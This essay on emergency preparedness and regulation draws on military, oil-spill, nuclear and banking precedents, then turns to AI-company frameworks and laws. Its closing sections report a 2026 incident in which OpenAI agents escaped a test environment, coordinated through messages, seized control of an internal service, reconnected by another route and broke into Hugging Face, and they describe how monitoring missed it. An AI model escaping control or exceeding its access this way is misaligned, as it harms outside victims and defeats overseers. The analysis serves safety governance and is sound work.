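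The claim is also weaker than it sounds. If officers play more than 100 campaigns, nearly everything will happen in at least one of them, but that doesn't mean anyone expected it. American carriers made a surprise mock attack on Pearl Harbor in a 1932 exercise, and the Japanese still surprised the base in 1941. The Navy was also unprepared for Japan's skill at night fighting, and the Allies lost four heavy cruisers to it off Savo Island in August 1942.

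The games also couldn't reveal that the Navy's own torpedoes were defective, because umpires assumed that the weapons worked. The Navy had hardly ever tested them with live warheads. It made a similar mistake before Vietnam, when it and the Air Force tested missiles mainly against drones that flew high and didn't manoeuvre. The Sparrow's predicted hit rate, based on those tests, was 71 percent.

The games were probably most useful for making a generation of officers familiar with the distances, supply problems and likely choices of a Pacific war. This fits the idea that planning can be more valuable than the plan it produces.

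### The German army after Poland

The German army looked for faults in its own performance after it defeated Poland in about five weeks in 1939, although organisations usually review their failures more carefully than their successes. The historian Williamson Murray found that the high command collected reports from its units and judged much of their performance inadequate. Infantry had been too hesitant in attack, reconnaissance had been poor, and columns had blocked the roads. Higher headquarters were often more critical than the units. The army then trained hard throughout the winter to correct these faults.

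In the First World War, by contrast, junior officers were neither able nor willing to give their superiors a realistic picture of the fighting in 1914 and 1915, according to Murray's *Complex Adaptation*, part of a study of how armies adapt. The German general staff had good channels for passing lessons upwards, but didn't make proper use of them until late summer 1916, two years into the war.

The generals also had a reason to dwell on the army's faults in 1939. Hitler wanted to attack in the west that November, most of them thought it was too soon, and their commander-in-chief used the infantry's poor performance as an argument for delay. This may have made the reports harsher. But the army did carry out the training, and repeated postponements of the attack gave it until May 1940 to finish.

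Germany then defeated France in six weeks. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, largely credits the retraining. The retraining must have helped troops who had to cross rivers under fire, but Germany also had a daring new plan, and the Allies had sent their best forces into Belgium, away from the main attack. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a victorious army can find its own faults than it is that doing so decided the campaign.

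### The plans of 1914

In the summer of 1914, Europe's great powers had very detailed emergency plans. Each had worked out how to call up its reservists and move them to the frontier on thousands of trains running to a fixed timetable. The plans worked well for moving troops, but they left leaders with few choices.

On 1 August 1914, the Kaiser received a report suggesting that Britain might stay neutral and keep France out of the war. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that this was impossible because an improvised move would produce a disorganised crowd of armed men. Germany had kept a separate plan for an eastern deployment until 1913, when the general staff stopped updating it. After the war, the general in charge of the railways wrote a book to show that his staff could have managed the change.

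Russia had a similar problem. The tsar wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, to avoid provoking Germany. His generals objected that they had no workable plan for a partial mobilisation and that improvising one would disrupt any later full mobilisation. He ordered full mobilisation, cancelled it the same evening, and ordered it again the next day.

Historians disagree about how far such plans caused the war. A. J. P. Taylor argued in the 1960s that railway timetables had forced Europe's statesmen into it. Others think the plans mattered because they gave an advantage to whoever moved first. Germany's plan was especially dangerous because it required troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days, so mobilisation led almost directly to an invasion. Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the political leaders understood this, accepted the risk of war and then gave the orders, without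 losing control to their generals. Fritz Fischer went further and blamed Germany's deliberate pursuit of power.

Trachtenberg's argument is a strong reply to Taylor, because a leader who knows what an order will lead to can't blame the timetable. But rigid plans can do harm without causing a war. Austria-Hungary sent one of its armies towards Serbia, then decided it needed those troops against Russia. The railway staff said they couldn't turn the trains round without causing chaos, so a large part of the army went to the Serbian front first and reached the Russian front late.

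An emergency plan should therefore include intermediate options. If a company's only rehearsed response to a dangerous model is to shut it down for every customer, its leaders may wait too long or do far more than the situation requires.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military held one of its most expensive war games, Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people. Some were real troops and others fought in computer simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, an imaginary country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them. He struck first, with missiles and small boats, and sank much of the American fleet, including an aircraft carrier.

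The organisers refloated the ships and carried on. They also restricted Van Riper, for example by stopping his forces from firing on some approaching aircraft, and he gave up his command in protest. The military later acknowledged in its report that the controllers had constrained the enemy until the ending was scripted and an American victory was certain.

There was a case for restarting the exercise, because thousands of troops had come to practise particular tasks and stopping after a few days would have wasted their time. Officials also said the simulation had put the ships unrealistically close to the shore. Pilots at TOPGUN also restart after a simulated death, because they learn more from several fights than from one.

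The problem was how the organisers used the result. The exercise was also meant to test new ideas about how to fight, and a scripted victory can't support them. An American general who faced irregular forces in Iraq in 2003 said the enemy was "different from the one we'd war-gamed against". Restarting a game does little harm if the organisers record and properly investigate the first result, but they lose most of the benefit if they keep only the second.

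### How an AI company differs

Fighter crews practise constantly, but AI companies practise for only some emergencies. Staff who deal with jailbreaks get regular practice from real attempts, much as pilots do from training flights. Hardly anyone gets such practice at responding to stolen model weights or withdrawing a popular model within an hour. A company would have to stage exercises for these emergencies and accept some risk, as the Navy did when it let crews fly closer to the limits of their aircraft.

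Companies face live opponents when they pay outsiders to break their filters, but this tests the software more than the people who have to respond. A better equivalent to TOPGUN would be an attacker who plans a theft, doesn't tell the security team when it will happen, and can exploit anything the defenders overlook, including managers' reluctance to lose revenue.

Success is also much harder for a company to measure than it was for the Navy. The Navy could count the MiGs it shot down and the aircraft it lost, so by 1968 it was clear that something was wrong. A company can measure how long its staff take to detect a planted attack, but it may never learn about a real theft. A year without a known theft could mean that the defences are excellent or that the alarms don't work.

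A chief executive can order training just as an admiral can, and may get results faster because the organisation is much smaller. But no company can give orders to the outside organisations whose help it might need. A chain of command can also discourage criticism. Angevine notes that criticism of the Air Force's wartime training stayed muted for years because many of the generals responsible still held senior posts. The Air Force also kept its outdated formation partly because the alternative was the Navy's. AI companies could easily be as reluctant to learn from a competitor.

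The Navy also had more than three years between the two bombing campaigns, and it used that time to train against types of aircraft its crews had already fought. AI companies release new models every few months, and each may behave differently and attract new kinds of attack. Repeating last year's drill may therefore train a team to handle a model that customers no longer use.

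## Does preparation hold up without binding rules behind it?

Companies in hazardous industries have often let their emergency preparations slip when nobody outside the company was checking. Rules have helped most where inspectors made companies show that they could carry out their plans. In two of the worst American oil spills, regulators had accepted a written plan without that proof, and the response fell far short of the plan.

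### The oil-spill plan for Prince William Sound

Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, which ran the local pipeline terminal and was owned by the oil producers, was responsible for the first response. It had added a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill to its contingency plan because the state insisted, though it considered such a spill highly unlikely. In the scenario, crews recovered half the oil from the water. Alyeska also promised in the plan to get equipment to a damaged ship in about five hours.

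The equipment took about 14 hours to arrive because the barge that should have carried it was out of service and workers first had to find and load everything. Several years earlier, Alyeska had disbanded its full-time response team and given the job to people with other duties. By one federal estimate, crews eventually recovered about 14 percent of the oil, including what they collected from beaches.

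In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke (1999) used the industry's oil spill plans for Prince William Sound as an example of fantasy documents, reassuring plans that nobody could carry out. He also found them in plans to rebuild society after a nuclear war and to evacuate huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown. The planners weren't necessarily lying. They were planning for events nobody had experienced, so they had no failures to learn from and could easily come to believe what they wrote. AI companies that plan for the theft of a dangerous model are in much the same position.

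The industry pointed out in its defence that its plan had warned that a spill of only 4,000 barrels would put oil on the shore, even in ideal conditions and with every clean-up method available, and that the officials who approved the plan knew this. That is a fair criticism of the regulators, but it also shows that a warning in a document does little if everyone carries on as before.

Even better preparation could not have recovered most of the oil. Federal auditors told Congress that the country had only a limited ability to deal with a spill this large, and they said in GAO's *Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* that better protection would require significantly more money. A plan that made this clear might have persuaded officials to spend more on keeping tankers off the reef.

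### What rules changed, and what they didn't

After the spill, Alaska ordered Alyeska to be able to start containing and recovering oil within two hours. The company had 38 days to comply or risk having its terminal shut down. Industry experts and lawyers worked out a much stronger system, modelled on the one at an oil terminal in Shetland, and the state later put many of its elements into law. So the companies largely designed their own preparations, as supporters of voluntary frameworks would recommend, but under threat of a shutdown.

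Alaska now requires the operators of the largest oil tankers to have enough equipment and people to deal with a spill of 300,000 barrels within 72 hours. Tugs escort loaded tankers through the Sound, and hundreds of local fishing crews train for a clean-up. Congress also passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made ship and facility operators plan for a worst-case spill, arrange the necessary equipment in advance and accept unannounced drills. The Act also phased out single-hulled tankers.

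The Sound has not had a comparable spill since. This is probably due mostly to escort tugs and double hulls, and the response system has never been used in the kind of emergency it was built for. Tanker safety was also improving worldwide. According to the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, large spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than ten in the 1980s, before the American law, and to about two in the 2010s.

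The same law failed badly in the Gulf of Mexico. Federal regulators had approved BP's response plan for the region, which was nearly 600 pages long. The plan listed walruses and sea otters among the local wildlife, although neither lives in the Gulf, and gave contact details for an expert who had died in 2005. The same contractor had prepared nearly identical plans for four other large oil companies, and some of those plans also mentioned walruses.

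On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and BP's well leaked for 87 days. BP's response plan had put the available recovery capacity at more than 490,000 barrels a day, about eight times the well's peak leak rate. The government later estimated that skimming boats had collected about 3 percent of the oil, or less than 2,000 barrels a day. BP also had no proven way to close a leaking well 1,500 metres down. Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke a few weeks into the disaster and reported that he thought most corporate contingency plans were fantasy documents.

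BP calculated its capacity figure as the rules allowed, from the pumping rate of each skimmer less a standard discount. This method ignored how thinly oil spreads on the sea, which can leave even a powerful pump with little oil to collect. Companies had therefore satisfied the rule without being able to recover oil at the rate they reported.

Regulators then asked for evidence that was harder to fake by requiring each company to show, before it drilled in deep water again, that it had access to equipment for capping a blown-out well. In 2012, they had Shell and an industry consortium lower a capping device to the seabed in about 2,100 metres of water. The exercise proved that the device exists and that someone can get it there, though one exercise in good conditions doesn't prove that it would stop a real blowout.

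### Graded exercises at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants rehearse for emergencies under much stricter rules. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and for days officials gave contradictory advice about whether people should leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by making adequate emergency plans, including those of state and local governments, a condition of running a reactor.

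Every two years, each plant holds a large exercise with the surrounding authorities. The NRC grades the company, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency grades the response outside the site. Operators have 15 minutes to recognise how serious a simulated accident is and another 15 to notify the authorities. The NRC keeps a running score of these decisions and steps up its inspections if a plant gets fewer than 90 percent of them right and on time. If the NRC finds the preparations inadequate and nobody corrects them within four months, it can shut the reactor down.

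The rule can be very expensive. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was finished in the 1980s but never operated commercially, largely because the county concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in planning. Clarke also studied Shoreham's evacuation plan, which failed to convince outsiders who had the power to withhold cooperation.

There is very little direct evidence that the exercises have improved real responses. No American plant since Three Mile Island has had an accident that required a large evacuation, so nobody has been able to compare high-scoring plants with low-scoring ones. The best example comes from the chemical industry. When a tank exploded at Taft, Louisiana, in December 1982, local officials evacuated about 17,000 people using the plan they had prepared for a nearby nuclear plant. This supports the idea that general preparation can carry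 over to a different emergency, but it is one event, and a parish with many chemical plants might have managed the evacuation without the nuclear plan.

Japan, a partial comparison, also held nuclear drills before the 2011 Fukushima accident, but a parliamentary commission later concluded that they had become a formality and hadn't prepared anyone for a severe accident. The emergency centre five kilometres from the plant lost much of its communications and had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, so staff had to abandon it. A strict grader might have noticed the missing filters. But the earthquake and tsunami had also wrecked roads and power lines across the region, and no one knows how an American plant would have coped.

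Even graded exercises can teach bad habits. For years, nearly every American scenario ended with a large release of radiation, because inspectors needed to see all the steps of the response. Staff came to expect it. In 2011, the NRC changed its rules to require more varied scenarios, including attacks on a plant and accidents that release little or no radiation.

### A prepared plan that nobody used

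Banking shows that leaders might not use a crisis plan even when the law requires them to have one and regulators have checked it. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made the largest banks write "living wills", which explain how the authorities could wind up or restructure a failing bank without a public bailout or a panic. American regulators rejected the plans of five big banks in April 2016. That December they barred one of the five, Wells Fargo, from opening new foreign units or buying non-bank businesses until it improved its plan, which it did within months.

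Switzerland's plan for a crisis at Credit Suisse was for the financial regulator to turn special bonds into shares, which would give the bank new capital at its investors' expense, and then restructure it. As customers withdrew their money in March 2023, the authorities instead arranged for UBS, the bank's main rival, to buy it over a weekend for 3 billion francs, with large public guarantees and emergency loans. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said afterwards that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

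Critics concluded that the living wills had failed the first time a global bank needed one. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, disagreed in a review that October. It said the plan was ready and the Swiss could have carried it out, so officials had a real alternative if the talks with UBS collapsed. It also found that years of regular meetings between Swiss, American and British regulators had helped them work together. But it identified gaps, including possible conflicts with American securities law when bonds were converted into shares. Swiss law also didn't provide for one important kind of public loan, which the government had to create by emergency decree.

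A fallback is useful in a negotiation even if nobody wants to use it, and disaster researchers expect planning to build the kind of contacts the regulators had. But a plan that ministers think could cause a worldwide crisis is a weak fallback, and they should have discovered and dealt with those doubts before the bank was failing. An AI company could have the same problem if its security team had a tested procedure for withdrawing a model from every customer, but its chief executive privately considered that far too drastic.

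### Why voluntary preparation fades

If a response team prevents a disaster, or nothing happens to test it, the people paying for the team see only its cost. Tankers had sailed from Alyeska's terminal thousands of times over almost 12 years without a catastrophic spill, so it probably seemed reasonable to give the response team's work to other staff.

Suppose a team costs $5 million a year and would halve the damage from a $1 billion disaster that has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The team saves $10 million a year on average, twice what it costs. But a manager who scraps it and stays for five years has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no disaster in that time. Most such managers will have saved $25 million and will look prudent.

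Politicians face similar incentives. In "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness. They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. This estimate comes from comparing places and years, not from an experiment, so it depends on how well they accounted for other differences. It is also an average, and the return on a particular programme could be very different. But even if the average return were much lower, neglecting preparedness would still be a costly mistake.

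Binding rules can weaken too. A commissioner in charge of Alaska's oil-spill rules later called them "too burdensome", and residents of towns who remembered the 1989 spill objected. But weakening a rule usually requires a public proposal, which gives people a chance to object. A company can cut a voluntary exercise from next year's budget without telling anyone.

AI companies have some protection against this decay because people attack their filters every day, so the staff who deal with jailbreaks can easily show why they are needed. Preparation for rare emergencies, such as the theft of a model, is in more danger of decaying. Anthropic removed its promise to rehearse for incidents in the same rewrite of its framework in which it removed its promise to pause, and the loss of the rehearsal promise drew far less attention.

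### What the laws require of AI companies

Governments have begun to require these frameworks by law. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a framework, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company secures unreleased model weights and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

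The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
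|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Write, publish and follow | Write, publish and follow, with details of how the company handles each subject | Write, follow and give to the EU's AI Office |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Penalty for breaking one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No fixed penalty, but fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

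A company can therefore be penalised in both American states for breaking its own framework. California State Assembly documents show that lawmakers there cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A company that only just counts as large under the law takes in that much roughly every 18 hours, so the fine alone won't deter it from releasing a profitable model. The law may still have more effect than the size of the fine suggests, because executives dislike being sued by a state attorney general and because the law protects employees who report violations.

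Companies must do what their frameworks promise, but they can change those promises. If a framework says that staff will hold a yearly rehearsal of their response to a model theft, skipping it could lead to a fine, but the company can skip it legally after deleting the sentence and publishing a justification. It can also keep its more ambitious goals in a separate, voluntary document. Neither state requires companies to hold exercises.

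The American definition of an incident is also narrow. Stolen model weights count only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". While SB 53 was going through the legislature, lawmakers limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model but hadn't yet used it to hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft to either state. Yet outside help would be most useful in the first days. The EU code asks for a report within five days of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights. Both states do count one kind of incident before anyone is hurt: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

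New York also requires each large developer to give the state a first, second and third contact responsible for answering officials' questions. This is a small but sensible rule, because officials would otherwise waste time in an emergency working out whom to call. The companies also pay for the office that administers the law, so it doesn't depend entirely on politicians' interest in AI.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. The law leaves companies to design and explain their own safety practices, and gives officials some means of checking them. The report finds that important decisions are still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also says that California needs more capacity to evaluate models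 and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. So after a year, the state required companies to plan but hadn't yet built much of the system for checking their plans.

### The companies ask for limits

In September 2026, after some of its agents had broken into outside systems, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked for common tests, independent assessments, incident reporting rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He admitted that, for now, frontier companies "largely set their own rules". Less than a week later, he backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that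 would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI had never before supported a federal requirement for outside audits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. At the end of November he proposed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. The other two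 principles would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances.

Amodei's main argument is that one careless company is enough to put the public at risk, even if all the others are safe. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The risk from a single careless company is the best reason to think that preparation can't replace rules. A company's exercises make its models safer to run and its staff quicker to react, but they do almost nothing about a rival that hasn't prepared. Good preparation also costs money, so if only one company pays for it, that company may fall behind its rivals.

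Amodei still thinks voluntary action has a role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic encourages new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Anthropic now also waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving future models. Anthropic could drop this limit if it became expensive, just as a company could drop a promise to pause.

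A company may ask legislators for something different from what it says in an essay. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's report that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Karnofsky's grey zone, in which nobody can show that the risk is either high or low, could last for months or years, and during that time officials could rarely prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

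In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out ideas the company was still trying to turn into legal language, such as those on slowing down. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply and thinks it misses the point, because a company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it would settle for. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. Amodei's November proposal sets a much lower bar for blocking models.

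Others distrust the proposals because of who is making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition encourages recklessness, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Shah (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Their motives are a good reason to read the bills closely, but they don't weaken the argument about careless rivals, which would be just as sound coming from someone with nothing to gain.

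### Could rules freeze poor practice?

The usual reply is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic and other safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws partly because it was hard to design the right policies for dangers that hadn't appeared yet. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. Lehane wants states to agree on common safeguards but says the requirements should remain open to change.

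The worry is reasonable, and it has come true in some older industries. The formula for skimmers let oil companies claim a capacity they didn't have, and nuclear staff spent years practising for the same kind of accident. If a 2023 law had required AI companies to test models with the multiple-choice biology questions common at the time, some might still be relying on them.

But this is mainly an argument against rules that prescribe a method. Alaska's requirement to deal with 300,000 barrels in 72 hours specifies a result, and operators can meet it with whatever boats and equipment work best. A legislature could similarly require AI companies to be able to cut off all access to a model within a set number of hours, and to demonstrate this in front of an inspector. The requirement could stay the same even as the software changed every few months. It would also place little burden on a well-prepared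 company, unlike a rule that makes it stop training.

A rule like that wouldn't settle when a company must stop developing a dangerous model, which is a harder question with the weakest evidence. Legislators could require the exercises now and keep debating the limits, though the companies' own warnings suggest there may not be much time. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any law that regulates AI, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Until that changes, the strongest American rules on preparation will come from the states.

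## Did preparation help when AI incidents came in 2026?

In the AI incidents of 2026, preparation helped companies respond to trouble more than it helped them spot it. In the most serious case, OpenAI models left a test environment in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had alarms, a response plan and staff on call. The alarms went off weeks before the break-in, but the people who answered them didn't see how serious the problem was.

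### Eight weeks of warnings

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) using the internet when it wasn't allowed to around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were leaving messages for one another. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

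Late on 4 July, an internal software service at OpenAI failed because agents had overloaded it. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. By 6 July, they had also blocked the weak points they knew about and warned the software's developer. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents were online again by a different route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face.

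Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Nobody connected it with Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company so that it could change them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation of the same incident, in which it had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

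OpenAI therefore needed only a day after the 19 July alert to identify its own models as the likely source of the intrusion and tell Hugging Face. But the alert came eight days after the break-in began, 22 days after staff had let the test continue, and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. It was also partly luck, because the activity that set it off was directed at OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of the intrusion only from Hugging Face.

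On 5 July, responders dealt quickly and competently with what they thought was the problem, a compromised server. Responders had come across the agents' message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or understand why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Shutting everything down took longer than finding the cause. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test from running, and by 23 July it had shut down all known work involving that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more, little-used version. A company that had practised locating every copy of a model might have found that version sooner.

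### Why nobody was monitoring the main model

Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that few staff used. OpenAI already had a system that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on this model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

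OpenAI gives a fuller reason in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had concentrated its monitoring on its main training runs and on frontier models that its staff used internally, because it thought these carried the most risk. It also ran the cybersecurity tests without the filters it applies for customers, to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI was therefore testing the prototype for dangerous skills with fewer safeguards than a commercial product has. Anthropic had a similar gap when its contractors used models without filters or logs. Both companies had prepared mainly for trouble from ordinary customers.

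OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after learning what to look for. A warning is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and in June the staff who received one decided to let the test continue.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the models had improved faster than the company expected, but that it could also have done some things better. If the experts are right, ordinary security work would have helped more than a better definition of a dangerous capability.

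### Which steps the framework covered

OpenAI had two frameworks at the time. The Preparedness Framework deals mainly with capability thresholds and the associated safeguards. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, also describes how the company handles incidents and summarises a separate document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan.

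| Stage | What the framework provided for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Automated monitoring, reports from employees and warnings from outsiders | Staff or tools noticed something in May, June and early July |
| Judging severity | A procedure for rating incidents and notifying the right teams | On-call staff let the test continue, and leaders missed what the messages meant |
| Containing | Teams to investigate the cause and limit the damage | OpenAI repaired one service and resumed testing, then shut the models down after 20 July |
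| Telling outsiders | A check of legal duties and of whether other contact was advisable | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| Learning | A review afterwards, if needed | OpenAI published a technical report and brought in outside reviewers |

The framework covered every stage in general terms, but its scope was less clear. It applied to models OpenAI had released and only "in some cases" to internal ones, when the risk came from a model getting around oversight. A model that escapes a test environment seems to fit that description. But strange network traffic is normal during a hacking test, so someone on call who sees it needs a more specific cue.

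OpenAI's planned changes indicate what was missing. The company is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing response plan and unifying how its safety, security and research teams handle such incidents. The procedure will list the behaviours that staff must report upwards, the response to each, and the teams involved. It will also specify who can pause work, isolate a system, notify victims and allow work to restart. The full response plan may already have covered some of this, since the framework gives only a summary of it, but OpenAI now says it needs to clarify who makes these decisions.

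The existing plan probably helped once OpenAI understood the situation. The company had response teams to call on, and they reported regularly to executives while the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings. We can only infer how much of this came from the framework, because any large technology company needs a way to respond to break-ins.

The public explanation took longer. Three days after the disclosure, other AI executives were demanding more details, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI first wanted to finish a review overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee. Disaster researchers would have some sympathy for the delay, since they put finding out what is happening ahead of speed. But other developers might have had the same weaknesses in their own test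 environments and could have used an early outline of the problem.

### Faster alarms and a default to stop

Some of the new arrangements are much closer to a usable emergency plan. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages them at any hour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

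Under the new rule, responders would have needed a reason to let the June test continue. They let it run because they didn't think they had a reason to stop it. The rule also resembles the if-then plans that psychologists have studied. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI has also built better ways to stop its models. In November, its *Safety* news page announced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI work. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is much faster than in July, when the shutdown took days. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and most of the delay in July came before anyone gave it.

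In September, OpenAI introduced a timetable for public disclosure and disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a case. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations will generally take longer, although OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

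OpenAI made these changes because of the incidents, much as Louisiana improved its evacuation scheme after traffic jams during Hurricane Ivan. Because OpenAI already had a plan, it could add the lessons to it. But the technical report's plan of action doesn't mention rehearsing how staff would respond. It does include continuous automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences, which will test the software but may not show whether a tired engineer would stop an expensive experiment at night.

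### The Astra pause

OpenAI's framework had a more direct effect less than three weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyber capability if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

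The finding had immediate consequences under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. At the High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce a model's risks before releasing it. At the higher Critical threshold, it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting slowdown as required by the framework.

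People often refer to the Astra pause as if it were a single event, but OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time:

| What OpenAI paused | How long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From July, with work restarting case by case | Hugging Face incident |
| Some reinforcement learning, in which models improve by trial and error, on models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
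| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Stricter safety requirements for training |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security standard | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Possible Critical capability |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Stricter safety requirements for training |

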